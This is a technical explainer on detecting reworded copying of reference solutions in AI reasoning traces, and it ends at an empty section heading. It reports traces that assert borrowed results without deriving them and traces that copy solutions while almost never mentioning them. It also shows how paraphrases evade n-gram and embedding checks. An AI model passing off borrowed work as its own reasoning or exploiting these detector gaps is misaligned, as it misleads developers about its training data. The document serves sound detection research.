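# Detecting reworded copying of hints and reference solutions in AI reasoning traces

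## Copied hints and why word-sequence checks miss rewordings

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers use these traces to train models on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. Many of their datasets include a complete worked solution to each problem, called a reference solution. Developers often put either that solution or a hint (a method, one step, or only the answer) in the prompt of the model that writes the trace. The model then gets far more problems right, but it may do so by restating the solution or hint, in which case the trace contains very little reasoning.

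Some restatements copy the hint or solution verbatim, while others, called reworded copies, take its content but change the wording. The simplest automatic check counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It detects verbatim copying but misses most reworded copies. Checks that compare meaning can mistake independent work for copying, because two correct solutions to the same problem resemble each other even when neither writer saw the other's work.

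### Why the solution is in the prompt

Much of the current interest comes from on-policy self-distillation, a training method that Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026). Ordinary distillation trains a "student" model to match the predictions of a "teacher", usually a larger model. In self-distillation one model fills both roles and only the prompt differs. The teacher's prompt contains the problem x and the reference solution s; the student's prompt contains x alone. The student writes a trace y. At every position t of that trace the model computes two probability distributions over the next token, one with the solution in the prompt and one without, and the loss is the average gap between them:

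loss = average over t of D( p(next token | x, s, y before t) ‖ p(next token | x, y before t) )

D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training adjusts the student to reduce this divergence and leaves the teacher fixed. "On-policy" means that the student trains on traces it generated. The method appeals to developers because it provides a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning on final answers provides one right-or-wrong signal per trace. It also doesn't require a second, stronger model.

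How much of the solution the teacher needs is an open question. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the original method always supplied the complete solution and that later methods kept this default without justifying it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) replaces the default with graded hints, starting from the full solution, which averages 657 tokens. Its audit of whether hints leak the answer did not count a useful method on its own as a leak. Anyone who looks for copying must also decide what counts, since a trace can borrow a method, an intermediate result or a whole argument.

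In the method that Zhao and colleagues describe, the teacher only scores the student's trace, so there is no teacher text to check for copying. In other pipelines, the teacher does write. *TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples one trace with part of the solution in the prompt and one without, then trains the model on preferences between the two. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, names direct copying of the supplied material into the trace as a key risk of its data generation. Researchers who audit the standard method also have the teacher write out traces, because that is the easiest way to find out how the solution affects the teacher.

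Pipelines commonly address this risk with an instruction in the teacher's prompt. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) print theirs in full in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. It includes the reference solution and instructs the teacher to truly understand each step, "do not copy or paraphrase it", and derive the same answer in its own words. The example prompt that Zhao and colleagues print is milder and instructs the teacher to solve the problem by its own approach after understanding the solution. The loss above does not measure compliance with either prompt, and a search for shared strings will not detect a model that breaks the rule against paraphrasing by replacing each phrase with a synonym.

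### What borrowed steps do to training data

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, measured how much of the teacher's accuracy depends on borrowing from the reference solution. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems from each year. Adding the reference solution to the prompt raised accuracy from 71.7% to 99.2% for 2024 and from 67.5% to 98.3% for 2025. A second language model then searched the traces for "unresolved reference borrowing", where a trace takes a necessary intermediate result or the final answer from the solution without deriving or verifying it anywhere. When those traces were no longer counted as correct, the scores fell to 75.8% and 73.3%, eliminating more than four-fifths of the gain in each year.

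One of their examples involves a count of 56 arrangements. In the trace, the model questions the number, gives no derivation, and keeps it "since the reference solution says this is the case". A student that has only the problem cannot get 56 that way, but it can learn from the trace to assert a number where the argument should be. The quoted phrase shows where the number came from. A trace that simply stated 56 would have the same gap and look like ordinary mathematics.

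The amount of copying varies a good deal between datasets. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared traces that three Qwen3 models wrote with and without the solution. A judge model that did not know which trace was which first confirmed the pairs in which the solution had turned a wrong answer into a right one. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems, 33.3% of the 105 confirmed improvements closely reproduced distinctive steps of the solution, and only 45.7% stood on their own as arguments. Of the 40 confirmed improvements on problems from OpenThoughts, a training collection, 10.0% closely reproduced such steps and 87.5% stood on their own. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but the difference is large enough that a copying rate from one dataset should not be applied to another.

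Solutions are tidy, and a model that has one in its prompt also tends to write tidily. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate a teacher that had the solution. Words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often accompany doubt and backtracking, fell from 10.3 to 7.9 per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1% to 33.9%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, notes that a reference solution in the prompt changes the model's behaviour at every token, including tokens that were already correct.

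It is less clear that copying itself causes the damage. The experiment by Peng and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities and no copied text. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, found that the solution barely changed the teacher's token predictions, and in Qiu and Agarwal's training runs, teachers without the solution often matched or beat teachers that had it. There is also some evidence that reference text can be decent training material. Ji and colleagues include a baseline called SPIN, which trains the model to prefer the dataset's own reasoning over its own attempts. SPIN had the second-best average on logic puzzles at all three model sizes they tested, but in mathematics it performed about the same as the starting model. These results narrow the case against copied traces to two problems. The traces are poor training data when they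 drop the steps between the problem and the borrowed result, and they mislead developers who count them as independent reasoning.

### One sum, three traces

A small problem shows what an n-gram check can detect. The problem reads "Find the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99." The prompt also contains this hint:

> Pair the first term with the last term. Each pair adds up to 100, and there are 25 pairs, so the total is 2500.

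The overlap score below is the one that Ji and colleagues defined for their audit of teacher prompts. It starts by listing all n-grams in the supplied text and removing those that also occur in the problem, since a trace that repeats the question has copied nothing from the hint. Copy<sub>n</sub> is then the fraction of the trace's own n-grams that appear in the remaining list. The calculation runs once for runs of four and once for runs of eight, and the two results combine as

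overlap score = 100 × (0.35 × Copy<sub>4</sub> + 0.65 × Copy<sub>8</sub>).

The longer runs get more weight because two writers are less likely to use the same eight words in a row by chance. Here are three possible traces. The counts treat each word or number as one unit and ignore capitalization and punctuation.

| Trace | Text | Shared 4-grams | Shared 8-grams | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
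| Verbatim copy | Pair the first term with the last term. Each pair adds up to 100, and there are 25 pairs, so the total is 2500. | 21 of 21 | 17 of 17 | 100 |
| Reworded copy | Match the smallest number with the largest. Every such couple makes 100, and with 25 couples we get 2500 altogether. | 0 of 17 | 0 of 13 | 0 |
| Independent solution | The first n odd numbers add up to n squared. There are 50 odd numbers here, so the total is 50 squared, or 2500. | 1 of 21 | 0 of 17 | 1.7 |

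The reworded copy takes everything (the pairing, the 100 and the 25) from the hint, but it scores zero. The independent solution uses a different fact about odd numbers and reaches only the same final answer as the hint, yet it scores higher because it and the hint both happen to contain the phrase "so the total is".

A copy can evade the check with only a few changed words, because each changed word breaks every n-gram that contains it, up to four 4-grams and up to eight 8-grams. For example, changing "the last term" to "the last one", "adds" to "sums", and "25 pairs" to "25 couples" replaces three of the 24 words in the verbatim copy. No 8-gram survives, ten of the 21 4-grams do, and the score falls from 100 to 16.7.

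The same copied passage also scores lower in a longer trace, because the score is divided by the size of the trace. A trace of 1,000 words that contains the hint once, word for word, and is otherwise original scores about 1.9. That is barely more than the independent solution scores by accident, even though the copied passage may be the only part that solves the problem.

### Thresholds and error rates

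To turn scores into verdicts, someone must pick a threshold and flag every trace that reaches it. Three rates measure how good the verdicts are. Recall is the share of real copies that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are real copies. The false positive rate is the share of non-copies that the check flags.

With a threshold of 50, the check flags only the verbatim copy. Recall is 50%, since it finds one of the two copies, while precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 1 also flags the independent solution. Precision drops to 50%, the false positive rate rises to 100% (there is only one trace that is not a copy), and recall stays at 50%. The check catches the reworded copy only at a threshold of zero, where it flags every trace. No threshold can catch the reworded copy without also flagging the independent solution, because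 the reworded copy scores lower.

Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, depends on how common copying is. Suppose a check with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate is run on 1,000 traces. If 100 of them are copies, it flags 80 copies and 45 non-copies, for a precision of 64%. If only 10 are copies, the same check flags 8 copies and about 50 non-copies, and precision falls to about 14%.

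The leakage check in *IdeaAnchor* flagged 2 of 50 outputs under each of two prompting strategies meant to prevent leaks, a reported leakage rate of 4%. All four flags were false positives, so the check's precision was zero. The outputs had used the word "criterion" as any academic text might, without referring to the supplied rubric.

### The TeachBack audit

Ji and colleagues computed the overlap score for traces that Qwen3-4B wrote on 256 problems from DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The model wrote four traces per problem under each of several prompts, for a total of 1,024 traces per prompt. Some prompts presented the last part of the reference reasoning, or all of it, as unfinished "working notes". One presented half of it as an authoritative reference solution, and another placed the same half in an earlier turn of the conversation. A further prompt contained the full solution,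 along with instructions to follow its approach, write a self-contained answer and never mention having received it. The researchers also recorded explicit mentions, meaning phrases such as "reference solution" or "according to" anywhere in the trace.

| Prompt | Solution supplied | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) | Overlap score | Explicit mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | none | 79.88% | 7,459 | undefined | 5.66% |
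| Working notes | last 25% | 87.30% | 4,210 | 16.09 | 21.78% |
| Working notes | last 50% | 88.28% | 3,606 | 21.42 | 11.91% |
| Working notes | last 75% | 86.72% | 3,308 | 24.91 | 7.62% |
| Working notes | all | 87.70% | 2,719 | 32.04 | 2.54% |
| Authoritative reference | last 50% | 87.79% | 3,391 | 21.26 | 73.05% |
| Earlier turn | last 50% | 87.89% | 4,045 | 21.71 | 1.46% |
| Follow it, never mention it | all | 99.12% | 1,314 | 28.06 | 0.29% |

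The traces in the bottom row are the most worrying. They are short and nearly always correct, and almost none refers to a supplied solution, so a developer who screened them for phrases like "the reference says" would pass nearly all of them. But their overlap score is 28.06, the second highest in the table.

Mention rates also failed to track reuse among the three prompts that supplied the last 50%. Their overlap was almost identical, between 21.26 and 21.71, while explicit mentions ranged from 1.46% to 73.05%. The mention detector mostly picked up the framing of the prompt. It also flagged 5.66% of traces from the problem-only prompt, all false positives because that prompt had no solution to mention. Three of the prompts that did supply a solution had lower mention rates than this.

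The working-notes prompt included an explicit instruction not to copy the notes' wording, yet it still produced the highest overlap in the table, 32.04, when the full reasoning was supplied. This is some of the audit's most direct evidence that copying has to be measured even when the prompt forbids it.

The overlap scores of 32.04 and 28.06 are harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues left the score undefined for the problem-only traces because those prompts contained no supplied text to compare with. But they had 1,024 such traces for the same 256 problems, along with reference reasoning for each problem. Scoring the traces against that reasoning would have shown how much overlap arises with no access to it, which is the purpose of a hint-free control. Without that number, accidental overlap could account for a small or large part of the 28 points. Some accidental overlap is likely because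 mathematical writing is full of stock phrases and standard manipulations.

The rise from 16.09 to 32.04 as the notes grow longer is also hard to interpret. A longer supplied text contains more n-grams for a trace to match, so the score can rise even if the model copies no more than before. The traces also became shorter, which raises the copied fraction for any fixed amount of copied text. Copying probably did increase, but the score cannot separate that increase from the effects of these length changes.

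The same ambiguity affects a result from Ji and colleagues. They tracked the teacher's traces while their training method ran and found that the overlap score fell from 13.13 at step 50 to 10.36 at step 250, which they took to suggest less direct reuse of the notes. Over the same steps, the mean trace grew from 2,976 to 4,873 tokens. Multiplying the score by the length gives a rough estimate of the amount of matching text, which rose from about 390 tokens to about 505. The model may have relied on the notes less, relative to what it wrote by itself, but it may equally have added more text around the same borrowed content or reworded more of it.

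Ji and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that paraphrased use of the supplied material can evade exact phrase and n-gram matching. The score can therefore be too high because of accidental matches or too low because of rewording, and the audit contains no estimate of either error.

### Penalties built on shared words

Some developers also subtract a penalty during training when a trace appears to copy or leak. The crudest method is to search for telltale words. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a detector with a list of terms such as "secret", "privileged" and "hint", and a penalty of 0.1 for each occurrence. The share of leaking traces rose during training, whatever kind of information the teacher had. The penalty lowered that share, though not substantially, and task performance stayed the same. Like the mention detector in the TeachBack audit,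 the word list can only catch traces that mention the hint, so it misses the reworded copy of the odd-number hint, which contains none of the listed words.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, built a more careful penalty from n-grams and longest common subsequences. A common subsequence is a series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, so it tolerates an inserted or replaced word better than an n-gram does. Their aim was to stop a role-playing model from writing its reply into its reasoning ahead of time, so the penalty compares each sentence of the reasoning with the model's own answer and involves no hint. It marks a sentence as copied under any of these conditions:

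- the sentence shares a 4-gram with the answer;
- it shares a 3-gram, and the longest common subsequence covers more than half of the answer's words;
- the longest common subsequence covers more than 80% of the answer's words.

The penalty is the fraction of reasoning sentences so marked.

A developer could apply the same rule to a hint, and the odd-number traces show what would happen. Both sentences of the verbatim copy share 4-grams with the hint, so its penalty is 1. The reworded copy shares no 3-gram with the hint, and even taken as a whole it has only seven of the hint's 24 words in order ("the", "with", "the", "100", "and", "25", "2500"), so its penalty is 0. The independent solution gets a penalty of 0.5 because its second sentence shares "so the total is" with the hint. A model trained under this rule would lose reward for solving the problem by itself but not for rewording the hint.

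Wang and colleagues chose not to add a comparison of meaning. They argued that "useful reasoning should naturally be semantically related to the final answer", so a penalty on similar meaning would punish the reasoning they wanted. The objection also applies to hints, though less strongly. Any correct trace for this problem will involve adding odd numbers to get 2500, whether or not the prompt contains a hint.

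## Comparing sentences as vectors

"Pair the first term with the last term" and "Match the smallest number with the largest" have only "the" and "with" in common, yet for a list in ascending order they give the same instruction. Catching such a rewording takes a score for meaning, and the cheapest one comes from sentence embeddings. A neural network called an encoder reads a text and outputs a vector (a list of numbers), and its training gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. The check then has five steps:

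1. Split the hint and the trace into sentences, or into windows of a fixed length.
2. Encode every piece separately.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each hint piece with each trace piece.
4. Keep the highest score for each hint piece, which is its best match.
5. Flag the trace if a best match reaches the threshold.

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b, each with d numbers, is

cos(a, b) = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>d</sub>b<sub>d</sub>) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

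where ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real vectors are long. The encoders that Bleckmann and Tschisgale (2025), in *Handling Symbolic Language in Student Texts*, compared produce between 768 and 3,072 numbers per text, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the hint's first sentence has the vector (2, 1, 2), and a trace contains the three sentences below. The vectors are invented, and each has length 3.

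| Sentence in the trace | Vector | Sum of products | Cosine with the hint sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the smallest number with the largest. | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| There are 50 odd numbers here. | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Let me read the question again. | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0 |

The best match is 0.89, so a threshold of 0.76 flags the trace and points to the sentence responsible.

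### Training on pairs

A language model's internal vectors do not work well for comparing sentences without further training. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested BERT, a pretrained network that outputs one vector per token. Averaging each sentence's token vectors (mean pooling) gave similarity scores whose rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.55 over seven test sets. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better, at 0.61.

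To fix this, Reimers and Gurevych trained the network on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Two copies of the network with identical weights encode the sentences, and a small classifier predicts the label from the two vectors and their difference. The classifier's errors are used to adjust the encoder. This training raised the average correlation to 0.75. They also describe a version that trains on triplets of an anchor sentence, a similar "positive" and a dissimilar "negative". Its loss reaches zero only when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least a set margin.

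Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2021), in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale*, trained directly on paraphrases. For a sentence s, its paraphrase t and a negative t′, the loss is

max(0, 0.4 − cos(s, t) + cos(s, t′)).

If the paraphrase scores 0.8 and the negative 0.5, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two scores apart until the gap reaches 0.4. The negative is the sentence in a large batch most similar to s, other than its paraphrase, because a random sentence would be too easy to reject. The English encoder, called SP, was trained on 25.85 million pairs. Wieting and colleagues had removed pairs that shared more than 70% of their three-word sequences, so most of the remaining pairs were real rewordings. The negatives came from a general paraphrase corpus that includes film subtitles, so SP was not trained to separate a reworded solution from a different solution to the same problem.

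Encoding each text separately makes large searches fast. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 comparisons. Reimers and Gurevych put the time at about 65 hours with a cross-encoder, a model that reads both sentences together. With separate encoding, the network runs only once per sentence. This took about 5 seconds, and computing all the cosines took another 0.01 seconds.

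The saving matters when a developer compares every trace with every solution in a dataset, for instance to learn how high unrelated pairs score. A thousand traces of 300 sentences and a thousand solutions of 20 sentences make six billion pairs but need only 320,000 runs of the encoder, one per sentence. The saving hardly matters for one trace and its own hint, since 300 trace sentences and 2 hint sentences make only 600 pairs.

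### Short hints in long traces

Encoding the whole trace as one vector, without splitting it into windows, means that a copied two-sentence hint contributes very little to the result. For example, suppose a trace has 100 windows and any two of them have a cosine of 0.3. One window is a reworded copy of the hint and has a cosine of 0.8 with it, while the other 99 have a cosine of 0.3 with it. Suppose also that the vector for the whole trace is the average of the window vectors, which is roughly what mean pooling produces. The table compares this trace with one in which all 100 windows have a cosine of 0.3 with the hint.

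| Score | Trace with the reworded copy | Trace without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace as one vector | 0.550 | 0.541 |
| Average over the windows | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| Best match | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A difference of 0.009 would vanish among the ordinary differences between traces. The best match keeps the whole signal.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, measured this dilution in document search. In one test, the encoder had to find the document containing a single planted fact. At 4,000 tokens, one vector per document worked as well as splitting the document into chunks. At 32,000 tokens, the single vector ranked the right document first in 8% of cases, compared with more than 64% for chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens. Their method encodes the chunks separately and averages them into one vector, so it doesn't use best-match scoring. However, they used the best chunk's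 score as the reference for measuring how much evidence a document's vector had lost.

Traces of a few thousand tokens are near the lower end of that range, where the encoders in this test, which were built on large language models, performed well. Many smaller encoders may miss part of a trace because, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, an encoder cuts off any text beyond its maximum input length. A copied passage late in the trace may then have no effect on the vector.

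Changes of subject within a text, as well as its length, can dilute its vector. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding together of long-text vectors mainly to these changes, which are common in traces that try one approach, abandon it and start another.

Large windows surround the copied step with irrelevant text, while small ones can cut an argument in two, as *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes. Overlapping, or sliding, windows make such a cut less likely but require more encoding. For detecting copying, a sensible starting point is a window about as long as the hint piece, with each window overlapping the next by half. In the odd-number example, one sentence of the hint contains both "each pair adds up to 100" and "there are 25 pairs". A trace could spread those two facts over a paragraph,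 and a two- or three-sentence window would keep them together.

Scores from different window sizes are not interchangeable. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of comments. With BGE, a widely used sentence encoder, the average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words. With another encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

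Best-match scoring also makes longer traces more likely to score high by accident, because every extra window is another chance for a false match. If one unrelated window in a thousand reaches the threshold, and windows behave independently, a trace with 500 windows has a 39% chance of containing at least one. Differences in trace length can therefore distort comparisons between prompts. In the TeachBack audit, the traces that could not contain copying were more than five times as long as those written under instructions to follow the full solution, so they would have more than five times as many chances to score high.

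### Choosing a threshold

A cosine of 0.7 can be interpreted only once someone has measured what copies and non-copies score with the same encoder. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, provide a simple calibration of SP, which they call P-SP. They used PAR3, a collection of foreign novels with several English translations of each, matched paragraph by paragraph. Two translations of the same paragraph are human paraphrases of each other, and such pairs scored 0.76 on average. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. They then used 0.76 as the cut-off for deciding whether a machine paraphrase had kept the original's meaning.

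The gap between the averages is wide, but the cut-off suits the paper's question better than it suits a search for copies. If the scores of human paraphrases are spread evenly around their average, half of them fall below 0.76, and a copy check with that threshold would have a recall of about 50% even on translated novels. Lowering the threshold to 0.43, midway between the averages, would catch more paraphrases, but we can't calculate how many more, or the false positive rate, without knowing how widely the scores spread around each average.

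A fuller calibration needs labelled examples of both kinds. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) describes one for a related problem, contamination in a fact-checking benchmark. It compares human labels for 180 claims with the verdicts at every threshold from 0 to 1. Accuracy peaked at a threshold near 0.6 for both encoders tested, reaching 75.6% for one and 82.2% for the other.

To detect copying, a developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% could take 1,000 traces known not to be copies, compute the best match for each and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Using best matches from full traces rather than scores from random pairs of sentences accounts for the greater chance of a high score when many windows are compared.

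None of these numbers carries over to another encoder. Liu and Shu found that the similarity of random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. With DeBERTa-v3, a threshold of 0.76 would flag most unrelated pairs. Thresholds also vary by subject within one encoder. The hand-picked thresholds for removing duplicates from *UGMathBench* (2025), a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems, ranged from 0.86 in algebra to 0.96 in set theory and logic.

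### Two solutions to one problem

Random paragraphs from a novel are easy to tell from paraphrases because they describe different events, though they may share characters and a style. Two independently written solutions to the same mathematics problem share the given quantities, the notation, many standard phrases and, if both are correct, the final answer. Their average cosine should therefore be far above 0.09, and the threshold has to lie in whatever gap remains between their scores and those of reworded copies.

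Work on duplicate problem statements suggests that gap can be narrow. *Physics-R1* (2026) used a language model to judge pairs of physics problems with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. All 17 pairs at 0.95 or above were close duplicates, meaning paraphrases or the same problem with new numbers. Between 0.85 and 0.87, only 1.5% were close duplicates, and the rest were different problems on the same topic. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) sets its similarity threshold at 0.9 because distinct questions from one paper often share so much background that they look alike. If different problems score this high, different solutions to the same problem may well score higher, though none of this work measured them.

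Low scores are more informative than high ones, which mostly show that two texts are about the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of programming problems, reports that fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. So a low score for a trace's best match is fairly good evidence that the trace contains no copying.

People usually compare solutions by their method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) prompts a judge to group two solutions together if one sentence can explain why both work. By that rule, the hint and the independent solution from the odd-number example belong in different groups, because only the hint relies on pairs with equal sums.

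Embeddings tend to track content more than method. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) points out that simplifying x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 and y + 5 + 5 to y + 10 takes the same strategy, yet the two solutions may have distant embeddings because the symbols differ. Conversely, solutions to the same problem share content but may differ in method. The independent solution's last sentence, "so the total is 50 squared, or 2500", is likely to get a high similarity score with the hint's "so the total is 2500", even if the reasoning before it is very different. Splitting the hint into clauses and leaving out those that only state the answer would remove that match.

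Comparing vectors can also miss a copy that changes its mathematical vocabulary. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different fields, such as the definitions of the identity map in set theory and in category theory. Given one statement, the best existing encoder ranked its partner first only 25% of the time, and the vectors clustered mostly by field. Training on matched formal and informal statements raised that figure to 28.9%. A model could disguise the pairing hint in the same way by writing "The terms are spread evenly around 50, and there are 50 of them". This keeps the idea that large and small terms balance but drops the pairs and the numbers 25 and 100.

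### Numbers, negation, roles and formulas

Even within a single sentence, an encoder can miss the detail that a mathematical step depends on. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in a number, in this case a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With four-digit integers, such as the 2500 in the hint, the encoders performed at the level of guessing. The result does not mean that "25 pairs" and "50 pairs" get identical vectors, because the task requires relating a number to a condition, which is harder than detecting that a number has changed.

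A high cosine is correct for a trace that repeats the hint but writes "there are 24 pairs", because a copy with a mistake in it is still a copy. But a trace that counts the pairs independently and gets a different number will also score high. This loss of numerical detail matters because numbers are often the most distinctive part of a borrowed step. Comparing the numbers directly works surprisingly well in the odd-number example, where only the reworded copy shares any numbers with the hint, apart from the final answer and the numbers in the problem. But it works only because the independent solver used another method, since anyone who paired the terms without seeing the hint would also write 100 and 25.

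Negation causes more direct errors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding. The original had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on shared topic, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation.

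Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 encoders by taking pairs of paraphrases and changing the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its structure. The altered version scored at least as high as the true paraphrase in 29% of cases when the change was a negation, 31% when it replaced a word with its opposite and 21% when it swapped roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger".

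In a trace, a model often uses negation to reject an idea. If it writes "Pairing the first term with the last term does not help here", it repeats the hint's wording but rejects the advice. A best-match check would probably flag that sentence, and might rank it above "Match the smallest number with the largest", where the model follows the advice in new words.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited cosine thresholds in software for AI agents. The audit tested 20 original sentences with nine encoder configurations. In all 180 comparisons, a reversal that kept most of the wording moved the vector less than a faithful restatement in new words. One deployed check was meant to flag edits that changed the meaning of an instruction by raising an alarm when the cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful edits. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study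 drug" left a cosine of 0.9608, and changed quantities were among the edits the check handled worst.

Much of this comes from wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category, but the audit exposes a problem for copy detection. Cosine falls as the wording changes, even when the meaning stays the same, so a threshold low enough to catch a thorough rewording will also flag sentences that keep the hint's words and contradict it.

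SP is especially weak at detecting swapped roles because it averages a sentence's word-piece vectors and ignores their order. For example, "The first n odd numbers add up to n squared" is true, but "The first n squared odd numbers add up to n" is false for every n above 1. Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so SP should give them the same vector and a cosine of 1. Encoders built on BERT do read word order, though not reliably. Fedorova and Musatow (2024), in *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification*, trained one on deliberately confusing pairs, such as descriptions of leaves with the length and width swapped. It classified 79.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85% to 87% for cross-encoders.

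Formulas are the least certain case. Bleckmann and Tschisgale took 100 formulas from German students' physics answers and wrote a correct and an incorrect verbal reading of each, such as "velocity equals acceleration times time" and "velocity is constant" for "V=AXT". They measured how often a correct reading scored higher than an incorrect one, over all combinations of formulas and readings. The best encoder, from OpenAI, reached 73%, and the other five ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 64%. When only the two readings of the same formula were compared, the best encoder was right 91% of the time. The formulas appeared without their surrounding sentences, so encoders may do better on full text.

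A trace could compress the whole odd-number hint into "25 × (1 + 99) = 2500". That line contains the pairing, the number of pairs and the total, but none of the hint's words. The choice of encoder would largely determine whether the line scores above or below the independent solution.

Training against these errors has only partly helped. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) added negated, reordered and spatially reversed sentences as negatives during training. The encoders became better at rejecting negations and spatial reversals, but the gains on reordered sentences were less clear. General search quality fell by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. Ralev and colleagues recommend using cosine only to find candidate pairs, then classifying them with a second model that compares the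 two texts token by token.

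## Classifiers and language models that read both texts together

The usual choice for that second model is a cross-encoder. It takes both texts as one input, with a separator between them, and outputs a single score for the pair. It produces no vector for either text alone. Its advantage comes from attention, the operation that passes information between tokens in a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and most language models). For each token i, the network computes a query vector q<sub>i</sub>, a key vector k<sub>i</sub> and a value vector v<sub>i</sub>. The weight that token i gives to token j is

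w<sub>ij</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d) / (sum over all tokens m of exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>m</sub> / √d)),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The operation outputs, for token i, the average of all the value vectors, weighted by w. In separate encoding, "all tokens" means the tokens of one sentence. In a cross-encoder, it means the tokens of both.

Suppose "couple" in a trace has a scaled product of 2 with "pair" in the hint and 0 with each of nine other tokens. Its weight on "pair" is e² / (e² + 9) = 0.45, against 0.06 for each of the others, so the hint's word strongly affects how the network represents the trace's word. If the texts were encoded separately, "pair" would not be in the sum, and the two words would interact only through the final cosine. BERT repeats the operation in 12 or 24 layers, and a simple regression function then turns the output into the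 score.

Fedorova and Musatow note that cross-encoders trained to recognize whether one sentence implies another give different scores when the sentences are swapped. This asymmetry is useful for copy detection. If a trace passage repeats a hint's step and adds a remark, the passage still implies the step, but the step doesn't imply the passage. A score for whether the trace implies the hint can therefore stay high where a symmetric score would drop.

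Joint reading adds more accuracy when the material is unfamiliar. Reimers and Gurevych compared the two designs on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When the training data covered all three topics, the larger cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.764 with human ratings, and separate encoding did almost as well, at 0.759. When the test topic was missing from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.603 for the cross-encoder and 0.531 for separate encoding. This is probably because a cross-encoder can compare two unfamiliar sentences word by word, while a separate encoder has to represent each one correctly without access to the other. Copy detection is closer to the second test because every new problem has its own quantities and argument.

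### The cost of reading pairs

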